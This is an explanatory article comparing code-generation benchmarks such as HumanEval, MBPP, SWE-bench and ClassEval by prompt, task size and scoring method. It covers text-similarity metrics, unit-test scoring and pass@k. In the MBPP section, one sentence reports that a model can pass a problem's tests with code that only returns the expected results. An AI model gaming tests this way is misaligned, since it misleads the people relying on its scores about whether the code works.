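# Code-generation benchmarks compared by prompt, task size and scoring method

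## What a code benchmark is made of

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes code. For each task, the model receives text and produces code, and a scoring procedure checks whether the code is acceptable. The result is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right, which people use to compare models.

Code benchmarks are hard to compare because their tasks can have very little in common. In one benchmark, the model completes a partly written line of code. In another, it changes a project of several hundred thousand lines to fix a problem that a user reported. Three design choices account for most of the difference between benchmarks: what the model receives before it writes, how much code it must write, and how the result is scored.

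### The parts of a task

OpenAI's HumanEval has few parts, which makes them easy to see. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 164 small, hand-written Python problems. One problem asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list. The model receives the signature, which is the first line of the function and states its name and parameters, and the docstring, a comment below it that explains in English what the function should do and gives two examples. It must then write the rest of the function, which in this case takes a single line.

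The prompt is everything the model receives before it writes. It can contain instructions, examples and sometimes tests. It often contains code as well. In HumanEval this code is little more than the function's signature, while other benchmarks may include a half-written file or an entire project. The task size depends on what the model has to add, which in HumanEval is the body of one function. Each HumanEval task also has a reference solution, which a person wrote and the model does not see.

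The last part is the scorer. HumanEval uses unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on a chosen input and check the result. A test for the list problem could call the function on [1, 2, 3] and check that it returns [2, 3, 4]. A HumanEval problem has 7.7 tests on average, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

A reference solution can also be used for scoring. When HumanEval appeared, most evaluations compared the model's code with the reference solution as text. Chen and colleagues objected that a correct program may look nothing like the reference. When a benchmark uses tests for scoring, a reference solution that passes them shows that the task has at least one answer the tests accept.

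A scorer can pass code that is faulty or incomplete (a wrong acceptance) or fail code that does what the prompt asked (a wrong rejection). MBPP, a set of 974 beginners' problems from 2021, has a task that causes wrong rejections. It asks for the number of capital letters in a string. The first of its tests, as reprinted in *Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility Matter* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026), expects the answer 1 for "PYthon", which has two capitals, so a function that counts correctly fails.

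Contamination means that the problems or their solutions were in the model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand to avoid this. Their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, and more than ten public collections there held solutions to problems from a single contest site. Saturation means that leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

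### One feature posed five ways

Suppose that a lending library wants its software to charge for books that come back late: 25 cents a day, at most 10 dollars, and nothing for a punctual reader. A designer could turn this into a half-finished line:

```python
DAILY_FEE = 25    # cents
MAX_FEE = 1000

def late_fee(due, returned):
    days_late = (returned - due).days
    return min(MAX_FEE,
```

The model has to write the end of the last line. The prompt already gives the rate, the cap and the way to count days, but it leaves out the rule that punctual readers pay nothing. If the model writes `days_late * DAILY_FEE)`, someone who returns a book four days early gets a fee of minus one dollar. A correct ending is `max(0, days_late) * DAILY_FEE)`. The two endings share most of their text, so a text-similarity score, which compares the code with the reference solution without running it, would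 rate the faulty one highly. A unit test with a book returned early would catch the error. *DevBench* (2026), a set of 1,800 completion tasks, gives the model the code before a gap and sometimes the code after it, then runs the result against hidden checks.

The same feature as a signature with a docstring:

```python
def late_fee(due: date, returned: date) -> int:
    """Return the late fee in cents: 25 for each day after the
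    due date, at most 1000, and 0 if the book is not late."""
```

    >>> late_fee(date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 3, 5))
    100
    """
```

A HumanEval prompt fully describes what a function must do but not how to compute it. It also fixes the function's name, the order of its inputs and any unit for its result, so a test can call the function regardless of how the model wrote it. The prompt includes no existing codebase, since a correct answer does not need one.

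In a class skeleton the fee is one duty among several. A class bundles data with the functions that work on them, its methods:

```python
class Loan:
    """One book lent to one reader."""

    def __init__(self, due):
        self.due = due
        self.returned = None

    def give_back(self, day):
        """Record the day on which the reader returned the book."""

    def days_late(self, today):
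        """Return how many days late the book is, or 0."""

    def late_fee(self, today):
        """Return the fee in cents: 25 a day, at most 1000."""
```

The model writes all three methods. The prompt describes each one but does not explain how they depend on one another. A fee should stop growing on the day the book comes back, so `days_late` has to use the date that `give_back` stored, and methods that each look right alone can still fail to work together. *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 handmade tasks of this form. Each supplies the import lines, a description of the class, its constructor (the part that sets up the data) and a specification of every method, with an average of 33.1 tests per class, according to *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025). The first task in the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing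 models and datasets, is a filter that authenticates incoming requests and logs them.

For the fourth version the designer needs a whole project. Programmers keep a project's files, with the history of their changes, in a repository. Anyone who finds a bug or wants something new can file an issue there. Anyone who has written a change can offer it for merging as a pull request, and the maintainers, the people in charge of the project, decide whether to take it. An issue for the library might read:

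> Charge for late returns. The system stores when a book is due and when it comes back, but our librarians still work out the late fee by hand and often get it wrong. Please put the fee on the return receipt. The fee is 25 cents a day, up to $10.

The prompt is this text plus the entire repository. The text includes the rates and the reason for the request, but no information about the code, such as which files print the receipt, whether a function for counting days already exists, or what to name the new function. If the hidden tests call `late_fee` and the model has named its function `overdue_charge`, the solution fails even if it calculates the fee correctly.

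*SWE-bench* made this format standard. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) considered existing benchmarks saturated and collected 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, each with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives an issue averaging 195 words and a codebase averaging 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The human-written change, called the gold patch, touches about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding those lines.

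The last version is what a colleague might type into a chat window:

> can you make it charge people who bring books back late

This prompt no longer includes the rate, the cap or the receipt. A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It may find the rates in a settings file or a policy document. If they are nowhere in the repository, it has to ask or guess, and passing a test that requires 25 cents would then depend on luck.

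Most real requests to coding agents state the problem and little else. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from two successors of SWE-bench. A bare statement of the problem, at most with some incidental context such as a link or a date, made up 88% of the real requests and 7% of the benchmark tasks. This may slightly overstate the difference, because the study kept only the first request of each session and so left out details that users supplied later. The real requests are also not all short. They average 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in the usual benchmarks. Still, the gap is so large that it would probably remain after correcting for these points.

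The five versions are not in strict order of difficulty. The half-finished line contains almost no English and leaves the least to decide. The vague request comes with more material than any other version except the issue, but most of that material is irrelevant. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with real projects in *PolyCodeEval*. They made tasks at four levels from the same 58 repositories: write one missing function, write one missing file, complete a project given only its skeleton, or build the project from a description in an empty folder. Because all four levels use the same projects, a difference in scores between levels cannot come from one level having harder projects.

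### The three choices in one table

The table compares thirteen benchmarks by prompt, task size and scoring method, ordered from the smallest task to the largest. Most entries for older benchmarks follow Yang and colleagues and *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, a survey of 178 benchmarks by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025).

| Benchmark | Prompt | Task size | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
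| CoNaLa | Programming question in words | Line | Text similarity |
| CrossCodeEval | Unfinished code, with other files from the project | Line | Text similarity |
| DevBench | Code before a gap, sometimes also after it | Line or block | Unit tests |
| CONCODE | Description and the surrounding class | Function | Text similarity |
| HumanEval | Signature and docstring | Function | Unit tests |
| MBPP | Short description | Function | Unit tests |
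| DevEval | Written requirement and repository context | Function | Unit tests |
| ClassEval | Class skeleton | Class | Unit tests |
| APPS | Contest problem | Standalone program | Unit tests |
| R-benchmark | Textbook exercise, with follow-up messages | Standalone program | Human judgement |
| SWE-bench | Issue and repository | Repository change | Unit tests |
| RealSWE | Casual request and repository | Repository change | Unit tests |
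| ProjDevBench | Software requirements | Whole project | Tests and review by a language model |

Comparing two benchmarks in the table is most informative when they differ mainly in one choice. SWE-bench and RealSWE have the same kind of task and scorer but different prompts, so a drop in score from one to the other is evidence of how the prompt affects performance. RealSWE also rewrites tasks from SWE-bench's successors, which makes the comparison closer. HumanEval and SWE-bench differ in both prompt and task size. A model that does well on HumanEval and badly on SWE-bench may be poor at making large changes, reading issues, or finding its way around somebody else's code, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

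Earlier surveys classified benchmarks differently. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) first divides them by direction of translation: description to code, code to description, or code to code. It then sorts the first group by level (statement, function or method, class, program) and by whether a task includes supplied code, test cases and a reference solution. These levels correspond roughly to task size, but they stop at the standalone program and so leave out changes to an existing repository. The division by direction fits newer benchmarks even less well. SWE-bench belongs to two of the three groups because its prompts combine a description of an issue with a repository's code. The paper's table of components also wrongly lists HumanEval as having no reference solutions, although every HumanEval problem includes one.

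In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) sorted nine benchmarks by programming language, usage scenario, number of prompts and how far a correct answer depends on code outside the function. They rated that dependence on a borrowed six-level scale and did not consider task size. They put a standalone function and a function that calls three other files in different classes, whereas Paul and colleagues put both under "function". Siddiq and colleagues were mainly interested in the quality of the prompts, and they also tested the effect of correcting them.

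Even surveys that agree on the categories place the same benchmark differently. Paul and colleagues classify the tasks in DS-1000, a set of a thousand data-science problems, as writing a statement, while Yang and colleagues classify them as writing a function. Paul and colleagues classify APPS tasks as programs, but *RealBench* (2026) classifies them as functions. Yang and colleagues list SWE-bench under single files, though its gold patches change 1.7 files on average and 31 in one case. Counts of benchmarks by task size therefore depend somewhat on who classified them.

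### How the published benchmarks are spread

In the largest count, Cao and colleagues examined 572 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. Code generation is the most common task, with 200 benchmarks. The rest cover tasks such as reasoning about what a program does, repairing it or detecting its defects. Python appears in 317 benchmarks, Java in 173 and C++ in 131. By task size, 64.4% of the benchmarks are function-level, 22.8% are project-level and only 3.7% are class-level.

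Project-level benchmarks make up a growing share of new benchmarks. Cao and colleagues counted 30 new ones in 2024 and 87 in 2025, while the total number of new benchmarks rose from 168 to 271, so the project-level share grew from about 18% to 32%. Almost all benchmarks still cover coding or the stages after it. Of the 178 benchmarks in the survey by Wang and colleagues, about 61% concern implementation, 5% requirements and 3% software design. In the library example, somebody had to decide on 25 cents and a cap of 10 dollars before any of the first four prompts could be written, and few benchmarks test that kind of decision.

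Cao and colleagues found that 18% of the benchmarks they studied were sources of data for later ones, and that HumanEval alone was a source for at least 15. A new benchmark can therefore inherit mistakes in an older one's tests or reference solutions. They also found that 82.5% of the benchmarks took no account of contamination.

Of the 572 benchmarks that Cao and colleagues surveyed, 210 score code by whether it passes tests and 162 by whether it exactly matches a stored answer. According to the survey's appendix, 84.2% of the benchmarks that score by tests ignored coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, and 14.1% considered and reported it. The introduction instead says that 84.2% of all 572 took no steps to ensure a reliable judgement, such as checking for high coverage. The yearly counts support the appendix, because they total 183 benchmarks for 2023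 to 2025, when most of the 572 appeared, whereas 84.2% of 572 would be about 480. A designer who never mentions coverage may still have written thorough tests, but readers of these benchmarks usually cannot tell how much faulty code would pass them.

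## Scoring code by its resemblance to a reference solution

Researchers took text-similarity scores from machine translation, where a program rates a translation by how much of its wording also appears in a human translation.

The early benchmarks that used similarity scores had short answers. CoNaLa, from 2018, has 2,879 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, most with a one-line Python answer. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) later used it to test how far similarity scores can be trusted. CONCODE, also from 2018, asks for one method of a Java class, given the method's documentation and the names and types of the other members of the class. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) used CONCODE's 100,000 training examples and 2,000 test tasks to try out a new score. CodeXGLUE, a suite of code tasks from 2021, took its description-to-code task from CONCODE and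 reported exact match, BLEU and CodeBLEU.

### Exact match and edit similarity

Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to the reference solution. An answer with one renamed variable counts as wrong, even if the program does the same thing. Ren and colleagues had three models and some human experts translate Java methods into C#. Human judges gave the experts' code an average of 4.25 out of 5, but it matched the reference in only 63.5% of cases, barely more than the best model's 60.2%.

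Edit similarity gives partial credit. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks*, define it recursively. If the two texts start with the same character, remove it from both at no cost. If not, try a deletion, an insertion and a replacement, each at a cost of one, and keep whichever leads to the lowest total. Edit similarity divides this distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1:

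$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(\text{answer},\ \text{reference})}{\max(|\text{answer}|,\ |\text{reference}|)}$$

Suppose a function should report whether a whole number is at least zero, and the reference is `return x >= 0`, which has 13 characters. A model that writes `return x > 0` leaves out one character, so its edit similarity is 1 − 1/13 = 0.92, but the function gives the wrong result for zero. Another model writes `return not x < 0`, which is correct for every whole number. Turning the reference into this answer takes six edits, four to insert `not` and a space and two to change `>=` to `<`. The answer has 16 characters, so it scores 1 − 6/16 = 0.63. A benchmark that accepted everything above 0.9 would accept the incorrect answer and reject the correct one. Exact match would reject both.

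### BLEU and CodeBLEU

BLEU counts runs of tokens that the answer shares with the reference. A token is a name, number, bracket, operator or similar unit, and an n-gram is a run of n tokens. For each length from one to four, the scorer works out p<sub>n</sub>, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. If the answer repeats an n-gram, the repeats count only as often as the reference contains them. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four shares by a brevity penalty (BP), which lowers the score of an answer that is shorter than the reference:

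$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \min(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c})$$

Here c is the number of tokens in the answer and r the number in the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

The library's late fee shows how this works on a longer line:

```python
# Reference
return min(MAX_FEE, max(0, days_late) * DAILY_FEE)

# Answer A: wrong, never charges a late reader
return min(MAX_FEE, min(0, days_late) * DAILY_FEE)

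# Answer B: correct
return max(0, min(MAX_FEE, days_late * DAILY_FEE))
```

All three lines have 14 tokens, so there is no brevity penalty.

| | Answer A (wrong) | Answer B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens shared | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Runs of two | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Runs of three | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Runs of four | 7 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0.48 |

Answer B has the same tokens as the reference but in a different order, which breaks up most of the longer matching runs. Answer A has one wrong token, which determines whether anyone pays.

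BLEU is even less suited to very short code. Neither answer to the `x >= 0` task shares a run of three tokens with the reference, so both score zero unless the scorer smooths the counts. Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that a seven-token answer also scores zero if only its middle token is wrong. BLEU also pools its counts over a set of answers before dividing, so the average of the individual scores can differ from the score of the set.

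CodeBLEU adds information about how programs are built. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

BLEU<sub>weight</sub> compares single tokens and gives keywords such as `int` and `return` five times the weight of other tokens. Match<sub>ast</sub> compares abstract syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program nest. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the answer's tree, ignoring names. Match<sub>df</sub> compares data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. It is the share of the reference's data-flow links that the answer also has, after the scorer renames all variables in order of appearance.

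Ren and colleagues work through a short Java function in which the answer converts to the wrong type, uses an undeclared variable and lacks a closing bracket. BLEU gives it 75.43 and the keyword-weighted version 74.91. The answer has 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees (61.90) and two of its three data-flow links (66.67). Averaging these four scores equally gives a CodeBLEU of 69.73. This is rightly lower than the BLEU score, but by less than six points for a program that does not compile. CodeBLEU helps more with a correct answer that differs from the reference only in a variable's name, raising its score from 75.71 to 88.04. It does little to correct the score of Answer A above, because the tree comparison ignores names and so treats a swap of `max` for `min` as a perfect match.

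### Agreement with human graders

The first evidence for CodeBLEU came from comparing automatic scores with the grades, from 1 to 5, that ten programmers gave to code on samples of 50 tasks. Ren and colleagues made this comparison for three kinds of task: writing Java methods from CONCODE's descriptions, translating Java into C#, and repairing faulty Java. CodeBLEU's correlations with the grades were 0.977, 0.970 and 0.979 respectively, where 1 means a perfect linear relation. BLEU's were 0.967, 0.940 and 0.923. Exact match's were 0.912, 0.968 and 0.999, the highest of the three metrics on repair.

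These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each rests on only three or four systems. All three scores ranked the systems in the same order as the graders on every task, and with so few systems, a matching order nearly guarantees a high correlation. A high score also doesn't imply good code. On the repair task, the three systems had BLEU scores between 90 and 93 but average grades of only 1.4 to 2.0 out of 5. A repair task starts from a function that is almost right, so even a nearly unchanged copy shares most of its text with the fixed version.

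In a larger test by Evtikhiev and Sokolov, sixteen programmers graded five models' answers to 472 CoNaLa questions, from 0 for an irrelevant answer to 4 for a snippet that solves the problem. OpenAI's Codex and an older specialised model had almost the same BLEU scores, 33.0 and 33.1, but the programmers' grades, converted to a scale of 100, were 60 for Codex and 40 for the older model. CodeBLEU separated those two, but it could not reliably separate three versions of the older model that the programmers rated at 27, 35 and 40.

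Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so the researchers made artificial ones by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's answers with better or worse answers from the others. With 81 real and artificial models, they checked how often each score agreed with the graders about whether two models differed significantly and, if so, which was better. BLEU disagreed with the graders on 18% of pairs and CodeBLEU on 17%. ChrF, a translation score that compares runs of characters instead of tokens, disagreed on 8%. When BLEU showed no significant difference between two models, the graders saw one in 86% of cases.

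They repeated the test on classes that implement cards from the computer game Hearthstone. They advise disregarding differences of less than five points on CoNaLa and less than two on Hearthstone. Those thresholds seem too low for BLEU. BLEU scores still conflicted with the graders' judgments on 12% of the CoNaLa pairs that were five to ten points apart, and on 27% of the Hearthstone pairs more than four points apart. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the artificial models reuse the same answers and the Hearthstone test started with only two real models. These limitations don't affect the gap between Codex and the older model.

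A published average also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. One CoNaLa question asks how to join a list of strings, and a model answered with code that builds a set from the wrong letters. This answer is useless but has a BLEU score of 48. Evtikhiev and Sokolov imagine one model whose answers are all like this and another that gets half its answers perfect and half completely wrong. Both would average about 50, but most programmers would prefer the second.

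### Agreement with test results

Graders can overlook a bug, so test results are a useful second check. Chen and colleagues, who built HumanEval, compared the BLEU scores of passing and failing answers from a Codex model with 12 billion parameters. Within a single problem, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. But they plotted only four randomly chosen problems and gave no overall measure of the overlap.

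*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) measured how well BLEU and CodeBLEU scores agree with test results, using Codex's answers to HumanEval problems in four programming languages. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated. For BLEU, tau was 0.48 in Java, 0.39 in Python, 0.25 in JavaScript and 0.11 in C++. For CodeBLEU, it was slightly higher in three languages and slightly lower in Python. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) reported similar values, between 0.14 and 0.46 for BLEU, but it used the same collection of Codex answers, so this is not independent confirmation.

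Several newer scores are designed to better reflect what code does. CrystalBLEU leaves out the most common n-grams, because almost any two programs in the same language share those. CodeScore uses a language model trained to predict what fraction of the tests a program would pass.

CodeBERTScore compares tokens by meaning instead of spelling. A small language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding code and the instructions in the prompt. For each token in the answer, the scorer finds the most similar token in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision P. Matching each reference token to the answer in the same way gives the recall R. The final score is either 2PR/(P + R) or, to give recall more weight, 10PR/(9P + R).

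Zhou and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a Java function that finds the position of an item in a list. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both give a higher score to a function that only reports whether the item is there than to a correct one with a different loop. CodeBERTScore gives the correct function the higher score. The overall gain was modest, since CodeBERTScore's agreement with test results ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, and METEOR, an older translation score, did slightly better in Java and JavaScript.

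The most demanding test of these scores is LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie"), a set of 3,117 pairs of Python programs that Dristi and Dwyer (2025) built in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*. The programs in each pair either look alike but behave differently, or look different but behave alike. Dristi and Dwyer measured behaviour with differential fuzzing, which runs both programs on many automatically generated inputs and counts how often the outputs agree. The reference program supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to write them down.

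Each pair consists of a reference solution from HumanEval, MBPP or one of two collections of longer programs, and a variant of that solution. In 465 pairs, the variant is a faster version, usually written by the language model GPT-4. In the other 2,652, a tool made one small change that could alter the result, such as deleting an operator.

Random inputs would often be invalid. For example, if a function expects a sorted list and its length, the generator has to sort the list and pass its true length. GPT-4 drafted such rules for each problem, and the researchers checked them by hand. The generator then produced 2,000 inputs for each pair of functions and 1,000 for each pair of whole programs. A pair's functional similarity was the share of identical outputs, averaged over five runs. It averaged 98.5% for the faster versions and 9.3% for the altered ones. This check could still miss differences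 that appear only on rare inputs, but it is far more thorough than HumanEval's seven or eight tests per problem.

All four scores that Dristi and Dwyer examined did badly. On a scale from 0 to 1, CodeBLEU's average error was 0.80, compared with 0.27 on an ordinary set of program pairs. The error rose from 0.27 to 0.73 for CrystalBLEU, from 0.57 to 0.79 for CodeBERTScore and from 0.08 to 0.75 for CodeScore.

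Their most striking figure, a 95.3% fall for CrystalBLEU, comes from a separate experiment with 100 equivalent and 100 non-equivalent pairs. They divided each score's average on the equivalent pairs by its average on the non-equivalent ones, so a useful score should have a ratio well above 1. CrystalBLEU's ratio was 8.60 when the non-equivalent pairs were solutions to different problems, but 0.40 when they were programs with one small harmful change, so the broken programs scored higher on average than the correct rewrites. The ratios for the other three scores also dropped below 1.

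Both versions of this experiment differ somewhat from the comparisons a benchmark has to make. Solutions to different problems are too easy to tell apart, since all the answers to a benchmark task attempt the same problem. The altered programs are probably too hard to tell apart from the reference, because a model that writes a function from scratch will rarely reproduce the reference with one operator missing. In a simpler experiment that avoids both problems, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of programs, one slow and one fast, that do the same thing. A score of behaviour should not depend on how alike the two programs look, but CodeBLEU's and CodeBERTScore's ratings followed visual similarity closely, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.88. The correlation was 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore.

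Training may help somewhat. When Dristi and Dwyer retrained CodeScore only on LoCaL pairs, its error on unseen LoCaL pairs fell from 0.46 to 0.07, while its error on ordinary pairs rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.48. But most LoCaL pairs that look nearly identical behave differently, so the model may simply have learned to give low scores to pairs that look alike.

### The case for similarity scores

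Similarity scoring doesn't require an environment for running the code. Before using tests, somebody has to write them, install the code's dependencies and isolate the generated program in case it does damage. Ghoummaid and colleagues give the example of niche languages such as Verilog and COBOL, for which few public tests exist. Similarity scoring also works on code that cannot run yet, such as the first line of a loop.

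Another argument is that tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Evtikhiev and Sokolov mention a request to remove empty (`None`) values from a Python dictionary. One answer removes them but also zeros, while another lists all the values. Both fail the tests, but the first needs only a small correction.

Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, checked whether programmers value such answers. They analysed responses from 46 professional programmers, who each saw 12 HumanEval problems with the reference solution and one model's answer to each, and rated the answer's usefulness from 1 to 5. Of the 213 answers that failed the tests, 90 (42%) got an average rating of at least 3, "somewhat useful". Only 2 of the 77 that passed averaged below 3. Usefulness ratings correlated more strongly with how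 little effort the programmers thought a fix would take (0.94) than with how correct they thought the answer was (0.87).

On its own, similarity was still the weaker guide. Edit similarity had a correlation of 0.48 with usefulness and BLEU 0.36, compared with about 0.61 for passing the tests. Dibia and colleagues then combined the two:

$$\text{combined score} = \min(1,\ \text{pass} + \text{edit similarity})$$

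Here "pass" is 1 if the answer passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, reportedly 14% stronger than the correlation for tests alone. It works because a correct answer gets full marks even if it differs greatly from the reference solution, and similarity only affects the ranking of answers that fail.

The 42% may be too high for failed answers in general. The researchers chose many problems because tests and similarity disagreed on them, including failed answers that looked much like the reference. The participants also estimated the effort of a fix without making one, and they had a correct solution in front of them. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and the two smallest had 350 million and 2 billion parameters. About a quarter of the rated answers passed the tests, and a stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix. A nearly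 correct line may also be less useful to someone who hands a whole change to a coding agent than to someone who is typing the code and can fix it at once.

### What a single reference leaves out

A reference solution is only one of many correct programs, but a similarity score penalizes every difference from it. BLEU can take several references, which reduces this problem, but most code benchmarks supply only one. Even CoNaLa has just 500 reference answers for 472 test questions. Dibia and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller than it sounds because programmers tend to write conventionally, so a model's solution will often resemble the reference. Their argument seems reasonable for a one-line answer but less so for a long function that could use a different algorithm.

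Nothing in the reference marks which of its details matter, either. In the late-fee example, the order of the two limits doesn't affect the result, but the choice between `min` and `max` does. The reference also omits other parts of the project. If a model adds `/ 100` so that the function returns dollars, its code still looks almost exactly like the reference, but a receipt program that treats the result as cents would print a one-dollar fee as one cent.

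A model that has memorised the reference solution through contamination gets a perfect similarity score, while one that works out its own correct solution scores lower. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had to leave Codex out of their Hearthstone test because it reproduced the reference classes, sometimes several in a row.

Similarity scores are still common. In *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems*, Borst and Sobernig (2026) reviewed 92 studies from 2017 to 2024 of tools that suggest code. BLEU was the most common measure, used in 15 studies. Eleven used pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k answers passes all the tests, and five used CodeBLEU. Their search ended in November 2024, so tests may have overtaken BLEU since. Dristi and Dwyer searched up to 2025 and found 93 papers that used CodeBLEU in an evaluation. Exact match was also common in the survey by Cao and colleagues. It is a more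 natural fit for completing a line, where the surrounding code narrows down what can follow. The completion benchmarks RepoBench and CrossCodeEval both use it together with edit similarity.

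## Standalone programming problems scored by unit tests

A correct answer can pass unit tests even if it looks nothing like the reference solution. These tests are easiest to run on standalone code, as in HumanEval and MBPP, the best-known benchmarks of this kind.

### HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval prompts leave out the tests used for scoring, though most docstrings include a few examples. To build MBPP, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, asked crowd workers with basic Python knowledge to write a short problem, a solution and three tests. Each MBPP prompt contains the description, usually one sentence, and the same three tests used for scoring.

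The tests are therefore part of the specification. One MBPP problem asks for the smallest missing element in a sorted array. Only the tests show that the function takes two numbers as well as the array, and the model has to work out from the tests what those numbers are for.

A model could pass a problem's three tests with code that only returns the expected results. Austin and colleagues found that this happened only occasionally, and that solutions usually passed other tests too. Unclear wording caused more trouble. One problem, for example, is described only as finding "the number of squares in a rectangle". They checked and edited 426 problems by hand. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, their largest model solved 63 before the edits and 79 after, so flaws in the problems caused a large part of its failures.

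### One problem from prompt to verdict

HumanEval's problem 136 asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the largest negative number and the smallest positive one. Where the list has no such number, the function should return `None`. One of the examples in the docstring says that [2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7] should give `(None, 1)`. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, print an answer from Codex, which in condensed form looks like this:

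```python
def largest_smallest_integers(lst):
    if not lst:
        return None, None
    negatives = [x for x in lst if x < 0] or None
    positives = [x for x in lst if x > 0] or None
    return max(negatives), min(positives)
```

The scorer runs this function against 12 tests. For [1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2] it correctly returns `(-2, 1)`. The list [2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7], which also appears in the prompt, has no negative numbers, so `negatives` is `None`, and Python stops with an error because `None` has no maximum. The answer therefore counts as wrong, although the correction would be short.

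### Contest problems and library snippets

Other benchmarks score harder or more specialised problems in the same way. The figures below come from *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022), except those for LiveCodeBench. Those are for its first version and come from *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024).

| Benchmark | Problems | Words per problem | Lines per reference solution | Tests per problem |
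|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| MBPP | 974 | 15.7 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| APPS | 10,000 | 293.2 | 18.0 | 13.2 |
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | 140.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 511 | not given | not given | 17.0 |

APPS takes its problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, such as Codeforces and Kattis. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into introductory, interview and competition levels, and sets half aside for training. Most of the test problems require a complete program that reads input and prints output. Austin and colleagues suspect that contest problems are hard for models partly because their wording hides the algorithm, whereas MBPP describes the task literally. If so, APPS tests whether a model can find the algorithm, while MBPP mainly tests whether it can turn a simple description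 into code.

LiveCodeBench also uses contest problems, from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, but records when each one appeared. It leaves out the hardest problems and those with several correct outputs.

DS-1000 contains short coding problems covering seven Python data-science libraries. Its 1,000 problems derive from 451 Stack Overflow questions. The prompt supplies the surrounding code, often with the asker's faulty attempt or an error message, and the model fills in a few missing lines. In about a fifth of the problems, the scorer also requires or forbids certain functions or keywords. For example, it can reject a slow loop where the library has a fast built-in operation.

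DS-1000's scorer seems to be accurate, even though the benchmark averages only 1.6 tests per problem. Lai and colleagues wrote the checks by hand, allowing for rounding and using statistical tests where the output is random. When they reviewed 2,800 answers from Codex, 1.8% of those that passed were wrong and 0.5% of those that failed were correct. A different model might make mistakes that these checks miss. *DSCodeBench* (2025), a later benchmark, criticises DS-1000 for vague goals, irrelevant forum chatter and a narrow range of test inputs. The chatter makes scoring harder, but real requests for help often include it.

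### Pass@k

A model's answers vary between attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem passes all its tests. The simplest way to estimate it is to generate k answers per problem and take the share of problems with at least one success, but the result can change a lot between runs. Chen and colleagues instead generated n answers per problem, with n larger than k (they used 200), and counted the number that passed, c.

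The estimate then comes from counting. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers out of n. A choice contains no success only if all k answers come from the n − c that failed, and there are C(n − c, k) ways to do that. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of no success, and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

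The benchmark's score is the average over all problems. Any k of the n answers are as good a sample as k new ones, so the estimate is right on average, and using every possible set of k answers makes it vary less.

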